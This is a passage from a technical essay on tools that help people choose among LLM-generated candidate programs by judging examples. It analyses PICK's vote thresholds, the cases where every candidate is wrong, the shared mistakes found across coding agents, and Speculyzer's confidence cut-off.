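| RedOnce | 9 | 7 | 17 | 14 | 13 |

Prasad and colleagues cite these counts as evidence that the work stays manageable as the number of candidates grows. That seems fair, since nine candidates took less than twice as many answers as three did. One trace can count against several formulas at once. On RedOnce, for example, a person downvotes three of the nine formulas by rejecting a trace in which red never comes on.

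But on RedBlue and RedOnOff, successful participants gave a median of three answers more than the limit. At least half of them must have changed earlier answers or given answers that didn't distinguish between any of the remaining candidates.

The most likely reason is the study's rule of four upvotes, as the RedBlue formulas illustrate. The correct formula requires blue to follow red at every moment. Both wrong formulas are looser, and one of them checks only the first moment. Every trace that satisfies the correct formula therefore satisfies all three, so any trace on which the formulas disagree violates the correct one. Someone who answers correctly rejects every such trace, and a rejection never gives an upvote. All four upvotes have to come from traces that satisfy all three formulas, which don't help to choose between them.

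When two candidates are nested, PICK may pair a trace that fits both with one that fits only the broader candidate. Each pair would then supply one upvote, so four upvotes would take four pairs, or eight answers. The median on RedBlue is also eight answers. This could be a coincidence, but Prasad and colleagues have published the raw responses, which would allow a check.

Drawing examples two at a time can also waste answers. PICK chooses both examples before the person judges either, so if the first answer eliminates a candidate, the second example may no longer distinguish between any of the remaining candidates. This can happen at most once per elimination. With three candidates, it raises the limit from five answers to at most seven, provided both examples were distinguishing inputs when PICK drew them. Pairing alone therefore can't explain a median of eight.

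"Unsure" answers add no votes, so they lengthen a run without bringing it closer to an end. Participants used that option, but Prasad and colleagues don't report how often, and it isn't clear whether their counts include those answers.

People who got RedOnOff wrong evidently tended to finish sooner, since the median falls from 16 to 10 when they are included. One possible reason is that a run ends as soon as every candidate is eliminated, without needing four upvotes.

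### What a second downvote buys

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. This is close to the error rate in Socrates, where 11.5% of users' answers were wrong. With four candidates and a threshold of one, a run takes at most three answers. The target remains after three answers only if all of them are right, so the probability of losing it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

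With a threshold of two, the run may take seven answers, but one mistake does not eliminate the target. The probability of at least two mistakes is 1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 15%. The same calculation works for higher thresholds.

| Elimination threshold | Most answers needed for four candidates | Probability that mistakes eliminate the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 7 | 15% |
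| 3 | 11 | 9% |
| 4 | 15 | 6% |

Most runs end earlier than this, so the actual risks should be lower. The first increase in the threshold reduces the risk most, and every increase can add up to four answers. Better questions also help; with ideal inputs and a threshold of two, choosing among four candidates takes at most five answers, and the risk drops to about 8%.

The benefit disappears if people make many more mistakes. At an error rate of 30%, the target has a 66% chance of dropping out over three answers with a threshold of one, and a 67% chance over seven answers with a threshold of two. The four additional answers add enough mistakes to offset the higher threshold.

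Confirming questions have the same drawback, since a mistake on any of them also downvotes the target. Successful participants on RedOnOff gave a median of 16 answers. At a threshold of two, a run of that length with a 10% error rate has about a 49% chance of including at least two mistakes. The rule of four upvotes probably helped with the Dates problem, but it also gives people more chances to throw out the target when it is on the list.

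Prasad and colleagues chose a threshold of two after pilot rounds of the regex study. In those rounds, raising the threshold from one to two reduced the share of participants who eliminated every candidate by 27% on average, and by 4% to 52% depending on the problem and version. They recruited only ten people at a time, and one problem had no correct candidate, so the figures don't directly measure how often the target survived. But they suggest that single mistakes were common enough to matter.

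### Mistakes that repeat

These calculations assume that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. If that were true, a tool could ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Asking three questions three times each would take nine answers and lose the target about 8% of the time, compared with eleven answers and 9% for a threshold of three.

Nowak analyses this kind of repetition and assumes that each repeat has an independent chance of error. This assumption makes much more sense for a noisy measuring instrument than for a person, who will probably give the same answer to the same question a minute later. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls noise persistent when a repeated question always gets the same response. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that persistent noise is important in many applications but much less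 well understood than independent noise.

PICK asks about a new string instead of repeating an old one, which helps with slips such as misreading a character, but not with a misunderstanding that affects both strings. In the VarNames problem, someone who thinks `_` can't be a variable name will probably reject `__` too. If one person in ten holds that belief, about one in ten will eliminate the correct regex at a threshold of two, just as at a threshold of one. The 15% in the table is therefore too optimistic where mistakes come from misconceptions.

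Nowak also proposes a method that reweights the candidates after each answer instead of eliminating any, much as APEL does. His main guarantee requires the tool to assume a higher error rate than the real one, so that no single answer shifts the weights too far. This suggests that a designer who is unsure how often people err should guess high. Under that condition, the number of questions grows in proportion to log(*N*/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of ending with the wrong candidate. Nowak's bound for repeated questions is worse by at least a logarithmic factor. But his proof for reweighting also assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of misconceptions.

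When the answers come from a language model, a tool can ask many more questions. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes a method that holds a tournament between the candidates' outputs. In its example, the task is to compute the length of a string, and the candidates return 6, 5 or 4 for "Banana". A model compares the outputs two at a time, and the one with the most wins advances. The winner is 6, which two candidates return, but one of them returns 6 for every string. The tool then prompts the model to judge whether these two programs are equivalent, and the model gives "Apple" as an input that separates them. The tool runs both programs on "Apple" to check that their outputs differ.

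The tournament tolerates some mistakes but not all. A mistake in comparing 5 with 4 does no harm, because neither can beat 6 overall, but a mistake in comparing 6 with 5 can produce the wrong winner if 5 also beats 4. For *N* candidates, the tournament needs at most *N*(*N* − 1)/2 questions of each of its two types. With nine candidates, that is up to 36 of each, more than most people would put up with.

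### When a run does not converge

Our limit means that contradictory answers alone can't keep two candidates live for ever, although Prasad and colleagues warn that such answers can keep PICK from finishing. Suppose one person accepts a string that only candidate A matches, and then accepts another that only B matches. Each candidate now has one downvote, so the next answer that separates them must eliminate one. Both can stay live for ever only if the person keeps answering "unsure", keeps changing earlier answers, or runs out of distinguishing inputs.

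Inputs can run out because some candidates differ on very few of them. For example, `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string. A person who accepts it gives `a+` one downvote, and no other string can add a second. If the threshold were fixed at two downvotes, PICK would never finish. The same would happen with one regex for the numbers 0 to 255 and another for 1 to 255, which differ only on 0.

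When there are fewer distinguishing inputs than the threshold, PICK lowers the threshold to match. `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string, so one downvote is enough. This lets the run finish, but a single wrong answer about the empty string now selects the wrong regex. Such inputs are often edge cases of the request, where people are probably least sure of their answers.

The adjustment doesn't cover every case. Suppose one candidate matches only "yes" and another matches only "no". They differ on two strings, so the threshold stays at two. Someone who wants both words accepts both strings, which gives each candidate one upvote and one downvote. No distinguishing input is left. PICK can still show other strings, such as "maybe", but neither candidate matches them, so the person's rejections change no votes. Under the published rules, both candidates stay live indefinitely, even though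 the person answered consistently and neither candidate is right.

A tool for Python or SQL can't adjust its threshold in the same way, because it can count only the distinguishing inputs it has found, not all that exist. If it stops after finding one, it may choose a program based on a single answer when a longer search would have found a second input. A tool with a fixed pool of inputs can run out even sooner, while the remaining candidates still differ on inputs outside the pool.

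## When the method can report that no candidate is right

If none of the candidates is the program the person wants, the best a tool can do is eliminate them all and return nothing. The person then knows they have to revise the request or get the program some other way. If a wrong candidate survives, they get a program that fits most or all of their answers, and they have little reason to doubt it.

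Prasad and colleagues list the ability to report that no candidate is right among PICK's benefits. But the method's central questions, which distinguish between two remaining candidates, can't produce that result on their own.

### Why separating candidates is not enough

The following argument is our own. Suppose a tool asks a yes-or-no question about an input on which two live candidates disagree. Whatever the person answers, one of the two agrees with them, so it gets no downvote and stays live. So at least one candidate remains after every such question, no matter how many the tool asks or where it sets the elimination threshold.

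Suppose the candidates in the rounding example are again half-up, half-to-even and truncation, but the person wants exact halves rounded down. They want 2.5 to become 2, 3.5 to become 3 and 2.6 to become 3, and none of the candidates does all of this. The tool asks whether 2.5 should become 3, and the person says no, which eliminates half-up. It then asks whether 3.5 should become 4, and they say no again, which eliminates half-to-even. Only truncation is left, but it turns 2.6 into 2 instead of 3.

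Starting with 2.6 would have eliminated truncation, but asking about 2.5 would then have left the half-to-even candidate, which rounds 3.5 to 4. In both runs, the person answers every question correctly and still gets a wrong program. Letting them type the right output wouldn't have helped, because at every step some remaining candidate returned what they wanted.

### What makes an admission of defeat possible

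A tool can eliminate every candidate only if it also accepts other kinds of evidence. There are several ways this can happen:

- The person gives an answer that matches no live candidate. Someone who wants an error message for exact halves could type that for 2.5, or choose "none of these", and contradict all three rounding programs at once.
- The tool asks a confirming question. Only one candidate is left, so an answer against it can leave none.
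- The tool requires upvotes. This doesn't eliminate anything in itself, but it stops the tool from selecting the last candidate too early and so leads to confirming questions.
- The person adds an example on which every live candidate is wrong.
- The tool picks two examples before the person has judged the first. Suppose a month-first and a day-first date regex have one downvote each, and PICK shows 12-25-2026 and 25-12-2026. Someone who wants the year first rejects both. The first rejection eliminates the month-first regex. The second string no longer separates anything, and rejecting it eliminates the day-first regex too.
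- The person changes an earlier answer, which can add a downvote to the last live candidate without bringing back any of the others.

The tools differ in which of these they allow.

| Tool | Can answers eliminate every candidate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PICK | Yes | It allows all of these except an answer that matches no candidate, since a regex can only match a string or not |
| TiCoder, judging tests | Not with tests that split the live candidates | A yes or a no always leaves one side |
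| TiCoder, writing outputs | Yes | The right output may be one that no candidate returns |
| The 2010 synthesis loop | Yes | No program in the library may fit the outputs, and the tool then reports that its components are insufficient |
| APEL | No | It changes the candidates' probabilities but removes none of them |
| Socrates | No | Each option belongs to at least one live candidate |

Socrates also can't report that no candidate is right, even though Alice's question about the three imaginary people includes the option "none of the above". One candidate, the program that blurs everyone who is not furthest left, falls under that option. Suppose Alice wants to blur only people who are neither blonde nor smiling. Nobody in the imaginary photo should be blurred, so she chooses "none of the above", and Socrates keeps that candidate. Its coverage condition requires an option for every candidate,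 but not for a person whose program is missing. A separate "something else" option would solve this.

APEL could report that no candidate is right if it treated "none of these queries" as another candidate. Suppose we give this option a prior of 10% in the library example and divide the other 90% among the four queries in their old proportions. We keep the earlier error rates and assume that if no query is right, the annotator is equally likely to choose any of the three results offered. Now suppose the annotator picks a result that only query A produces on the first database, one that only B produces on the second, and one that only C produces on the third. The probability of "none of these" rises to about 67%, and A's falls to 18%. Without the extra option, A would lead with 57%, although two of the three answers contradict it.

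### Two runs on the Dates problem

The Dates problem from the PICK regex study, in which all four candidates were wrong, shows how much depends on these details. The person wants valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy. We call the candidates D1 to D4:

- D1 requires a two-digit year.
- D2 rejects the 31st of every month, and 29 February.
- D3 swaps the lengths of the 30-day and 31-day months.
- D4 is `\d{2}/\d{2}/\d{4}`, which accepts any digits.

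Suppose the first two strings are 01/31/2024 and 12/31/2024. The person makes no mistakes, and the elimination threshold is two. The table gives the running totals.

| String | Answer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `01/31/2024` | Accept | 1 down | 1 down | 1 down | 1 up |
| `12/31/2024` | Accept | 2 down | 2 down | 2 down | 2 up |
| `99/99/9999` | Reject | 2 down | 2 down | 2 down | 2 up, 1 down |
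| `00/00/0000` | Reject | 2 down | 2 down | 2 down | 2 up, 2 down |

After two answers, only D4 is live, with two upvotes. PICK's default setting requires one upvote, so the tool would stop here and return a regex that accepts 99/99/9999. The study version required four, so it would continue with confirming questions. The next two rejections eliminate D4, and PICK correctly reports that no candidate is left. (PICK would also show strings that D4 doesn't match, but rejecting those changes no votes.)

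Confirming questions work well on D4 because fewer than 4% of the 100 million strings it matches are real dates. If PICK chose among these strings uniformly at random, the chance that a careful person would accept two more before rejecting two would be only about 0.4%.

With other strings, the same person gets a different result from the same candidates:

| String | Answer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
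| `01/15/24` | Reject | 1 down | – | – | – |
| `03/15/2024` | Accept | 2 down | 1 up | 1 up | 1 up |
| `04/31/2024` | Reject | 2 down | 1 up | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down |
| `99/99/9999` | Reject | 2 down | 1 up | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down |
| `06/31/2024` | Reject | 2 down | 1 up | 1 up, 2 down | 1 up, 3 down |

D2 is the only candidate left, and no answer has contradicted it. The default setting selects it immediately. Requiring four upvotes would probably give the same result after a few more answers, because every string D2 matches is a real date and the person will accept it.

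To show that D2 is wrong, the tool has to present a real date that D2 rejects, such as 31 January. PICK's confirming questions include strings that the remaining candidate rejects, but nearly all of these are nonsense. Even among the strings D2 rejects that have the right pattern of digits and slashes, only about one in 1,300 is a real date. Confirming questions are therefore much better at catching a candidate that accepts too much than one that accepts too little.

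Many PICK users in the study eliminated all four candidates. A participant who made no mistakes could eliminate D2 only by accepting two dates that it misses. So some participants must have seen such dates, or some must have reached the right outcome through mistakes.

A developer might well think of the two strings that made the first run succeed, since the last day of a month is an obvious case to test. A language model would probably suggest them too. PICK accepts strings from both developers and language models, and for a candidate like D2 these may be more useful than more computed strings.

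### Inputs on which every candidate is wrong

The second run also shows how comparisons can stop exposing a mistake. At the start, 31 January 2024 is a distinguishing input because D4 accepts it and the others don't. Once D4 is eliminated, all the live candidates reject that date, so comparing them no longer leads PICK to ask about it. If all the candidates had shared the mistake from the start, no comparison would have led to that date.

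This matters only if generated programs share mistakes, and there is good evidence that they can. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a well-known 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. N-version programming means having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among the programs on each result, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. In the original experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

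Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents. The program must decide from a set of radar points whether to authorise launching an interceptor missile, and most of its 15 conditions involve geometry. The researchers used five agent systems with 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

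Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 failed on some inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if 16 of the programs shared one set of failures and two others shared a different set.

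The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line, the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) also contains them. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

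Anyone could judge this case from a drawing of the three points and a circle. But a tool never shows the drawing if all its candidates make the mistake.

Using different agents helped only a little. Among the faulty programs, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system failed on identical inputs (65%), compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%). For pairs in different programming languages, the figure was also 55%. Sending a request to several models, as PICK can, should reduce shared mistakes but won't reliably remove them.

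The chance that a shared mistake would go completely undetected depends on how common it is. If a tool picked four of these 48 programs at random, all four would come from the group of 16 in just under 1% of cases, so usually at least one candidate would behave differently. But if a model made some mistake in nine out of ten attempts, four independent attempts would all contain it about 66% of the time.

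A tool that tests programs on random inputs may also miss a difference that exists. The 16 programs failed on at most 419 of the million inputs, or about one in 2,400. All of them had passed the 200 tests, and a short random search could easily find no difference between them and a correct program.

The study used a single specification with known geometric traps, and the agents' training data may have included parts of the 1986 experiment. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The exact rates would differ for ordinary requests, but the study shows that candidates from different companies' models can agree in detail and all be wrong.

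Voting between the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and took the majority result for each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. But a group fails when two of its three members make the same mistake.

Adding a candidate that deliberately behaves differently can expose a mistake that the other candidates share. For example, a variant of D2 that allows 31 days in January would disagree with D2 about 01/31/2024, and PICK could then show the user that date to classify. PICK's option of changing candidates mechanically could produce such variants, but someone would need a good guess about where the mistake is, because changing another part of the regex doesn't help.

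### Speculyzer declines without asking anyone

Some systems automatically decide whether any candidate is right. In *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, Li, Key and Ellis (2022) introduced an early one, Speculyzer, which is designed to return nothing when it can't solve a problem. They reasoned that fixing subtly wrong code can be harder than writing the program yourself.

Speculyzer has a language model write 100 programs for a request and, separately, a set of checks. Some checks are ordinary tests with an input and an expected output. Others state a relation that should always hold, for example that subtracting one list from another gives a list of the same length. Speculyzer runs the programs against the checks and uses a small statistical model to estimate the probability that each program is correct. The estimate depends mainly on how many checks the program passes, how many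 other programs behave the same way on them, and the probability the language model assigned to the program's text.

If every program falls below a chosen probability, Speculyzer returns none. Raising this cut-off prevents errors but rejects some correct programs. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off with Codex models on HumanEval's Python tasks, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of answered tasks for which the top program is correct. Recall is the share of solvable tasks for which Speculyzer returns a correct program first.

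| Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | 90.7% |
| Strict | 100% | 44.4% |

Without a strict cut-off, recall could reach 93.4%, so eliminating the last errors meant losing more than half of the correct answers. The perfect precision is also uncertain, because HumanEval has only 164 tasks and the method returned at most 73 programs. Even if all 73 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%.

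Speculyzer needs no answers from the person, so fatigue and slips don't affect it. But like DiffCodeGen, it treats agreement between programs as a sign that they are correct, so a shared mistake like the one about circles would raise its confidence. A tool could still use such an estimate as a warning, and ask more confirming questions before selecting a program if every candidate looks doubtful.

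### False defeat

A person who makes mistakes can also eliminate every candidate when one of them is right. That risk is one reason why PICK's usual elimination threshold is two instead of one. A higher threshold makes mistakes less likely to eliminate the right candidate, but it also takes more correct answers to eliminate a wrong one.

False defeats still happened in the access-control study, where a correct policy was always on the list. Participants in each PICK group were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every policy. Prasad and colleagues didn't test whether the difference was significant because they hadn't planned the comparison. They suggest that the thresholds may need adjusting.

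They also see a benefit in this result. A PICK user who ends up with nothing at least knows something is wrong, whereas someone who picks a slightly wrong policy from the list may not notice for a long time.

The study's accuracy figures give this view some support. On average, about 56% of the control group and 34% of PICK users got the wrong outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of the 50 people in the control group rejected every policy. Two to four times as many would be 6 to 12 people in each PICK group, or 12 to 24%. Only 10 to 22% of PICK users would then have ended with a wrong policy, compared with up to half of the control group. In that case, PICK would have reduced silent errors by much more than the overall accuracy figures suggest.

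Whether returning no answer is safer depends on what people do next, which the studies didn't measure. An administrator who checks their answers and tries again loses only a few minutes, but one who gives up and picks a policy from the list by eye is no better off than the control group. It also depends on the task. A policy that lets the wrong people edit financial records can do far more harm than another hour without a new policy, but someone who needs a regex for a quick search may prefer an imperfect one to none.

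A false defeat may also mislead the person about what went wrong. Suppose people eliminate every candidate in 70% of runs without the target, roughly as in the Dates problem, and in 10% of runs with it. If the model includes the target in half of all runs, then in 100 runs the method will correctly report that no candidate is right 35 times and wrongly report it 5 times. If the model includes the target in 90% of runs, those numbers become 7 and 9. As models improve, an empty list will more often mean that the person made a mistake.

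### What to do when no candidate is left

Prasad and colleagues list three possible causes. The person may have misjudged an example, the model may have produced no correct candidate, or the person may not have had a consistent idea of what they wanted. PICK doesn't determine which applies, but it offers two ways to continue.

The first is to review the answers, since correcting just one can bring a candidate back. In the VarNames problem, for instance, a person who rejects `_` and `__` as variable names eliminates the correct regex. If they reread the description and accept one of these strings, the regex has only one downvote left and becomes a candidate again.

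PICK could make this easier by using the votes it already has to show the eliminated candidate with the fewest downvotes, next to the answers that count against it. Someone who sees that a promising regex was eliminated only because of the answers for `_` and `__` would know to check those first.

The second way is to revise the request. PICK then applies the earlier answers to the new candidates. Suppose the person from the first Dates run now asks for dates that respect the length of each month. The model returns D2 again, along with two new regexes, one that allows 31 days in every month and one that is fully correct. The stored answers give D2 two downvotes, which eliminate it before the person sees a question. The other two each start with two upvotes. The person then rejects 02/30/2024 and 04/31/2024, which eliminates the regex that allows 31 days in every month, and PICK selects the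 correct one after only two new answers.

Prasad and colleagues say that keeping the answers has been immensely valuable in their own use of the tool, and that the tool can be extremely frustrating without this feature. They didn't test it in their studies.

Stored answers can also do harm if they are wrong. If the person in the VarNames example revises the request without correcting their answers, the model may well write the correct regex again, and PICK will immediately eliminate it again. Correct regexes are also eliminated when the person changes their mind. Someone who switches the dates to day-first order has already accepted 01/31/2024 and 12/31/2024, and these answers eliminate every regex that strictly requires the new order. It therefore makes sense to review the answers before revising the request, and again afterwards if its meaning has changed.

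*Human Judgment as a Specification* (2026), a blog post from the Brown University programming-languages research group (Brown PLT) that includes PICK's designers, treats an empty list as a useful result. On this view, the person's answers are a specification, and an empty list means that no program the model produced satisfies it. This fits the first Dates run, where the four answers correctly describe part of what a date is and no candidate matches all of them. After a false defeat, however, the specification contains the mistake, so a program that satisfied it would be wrong.
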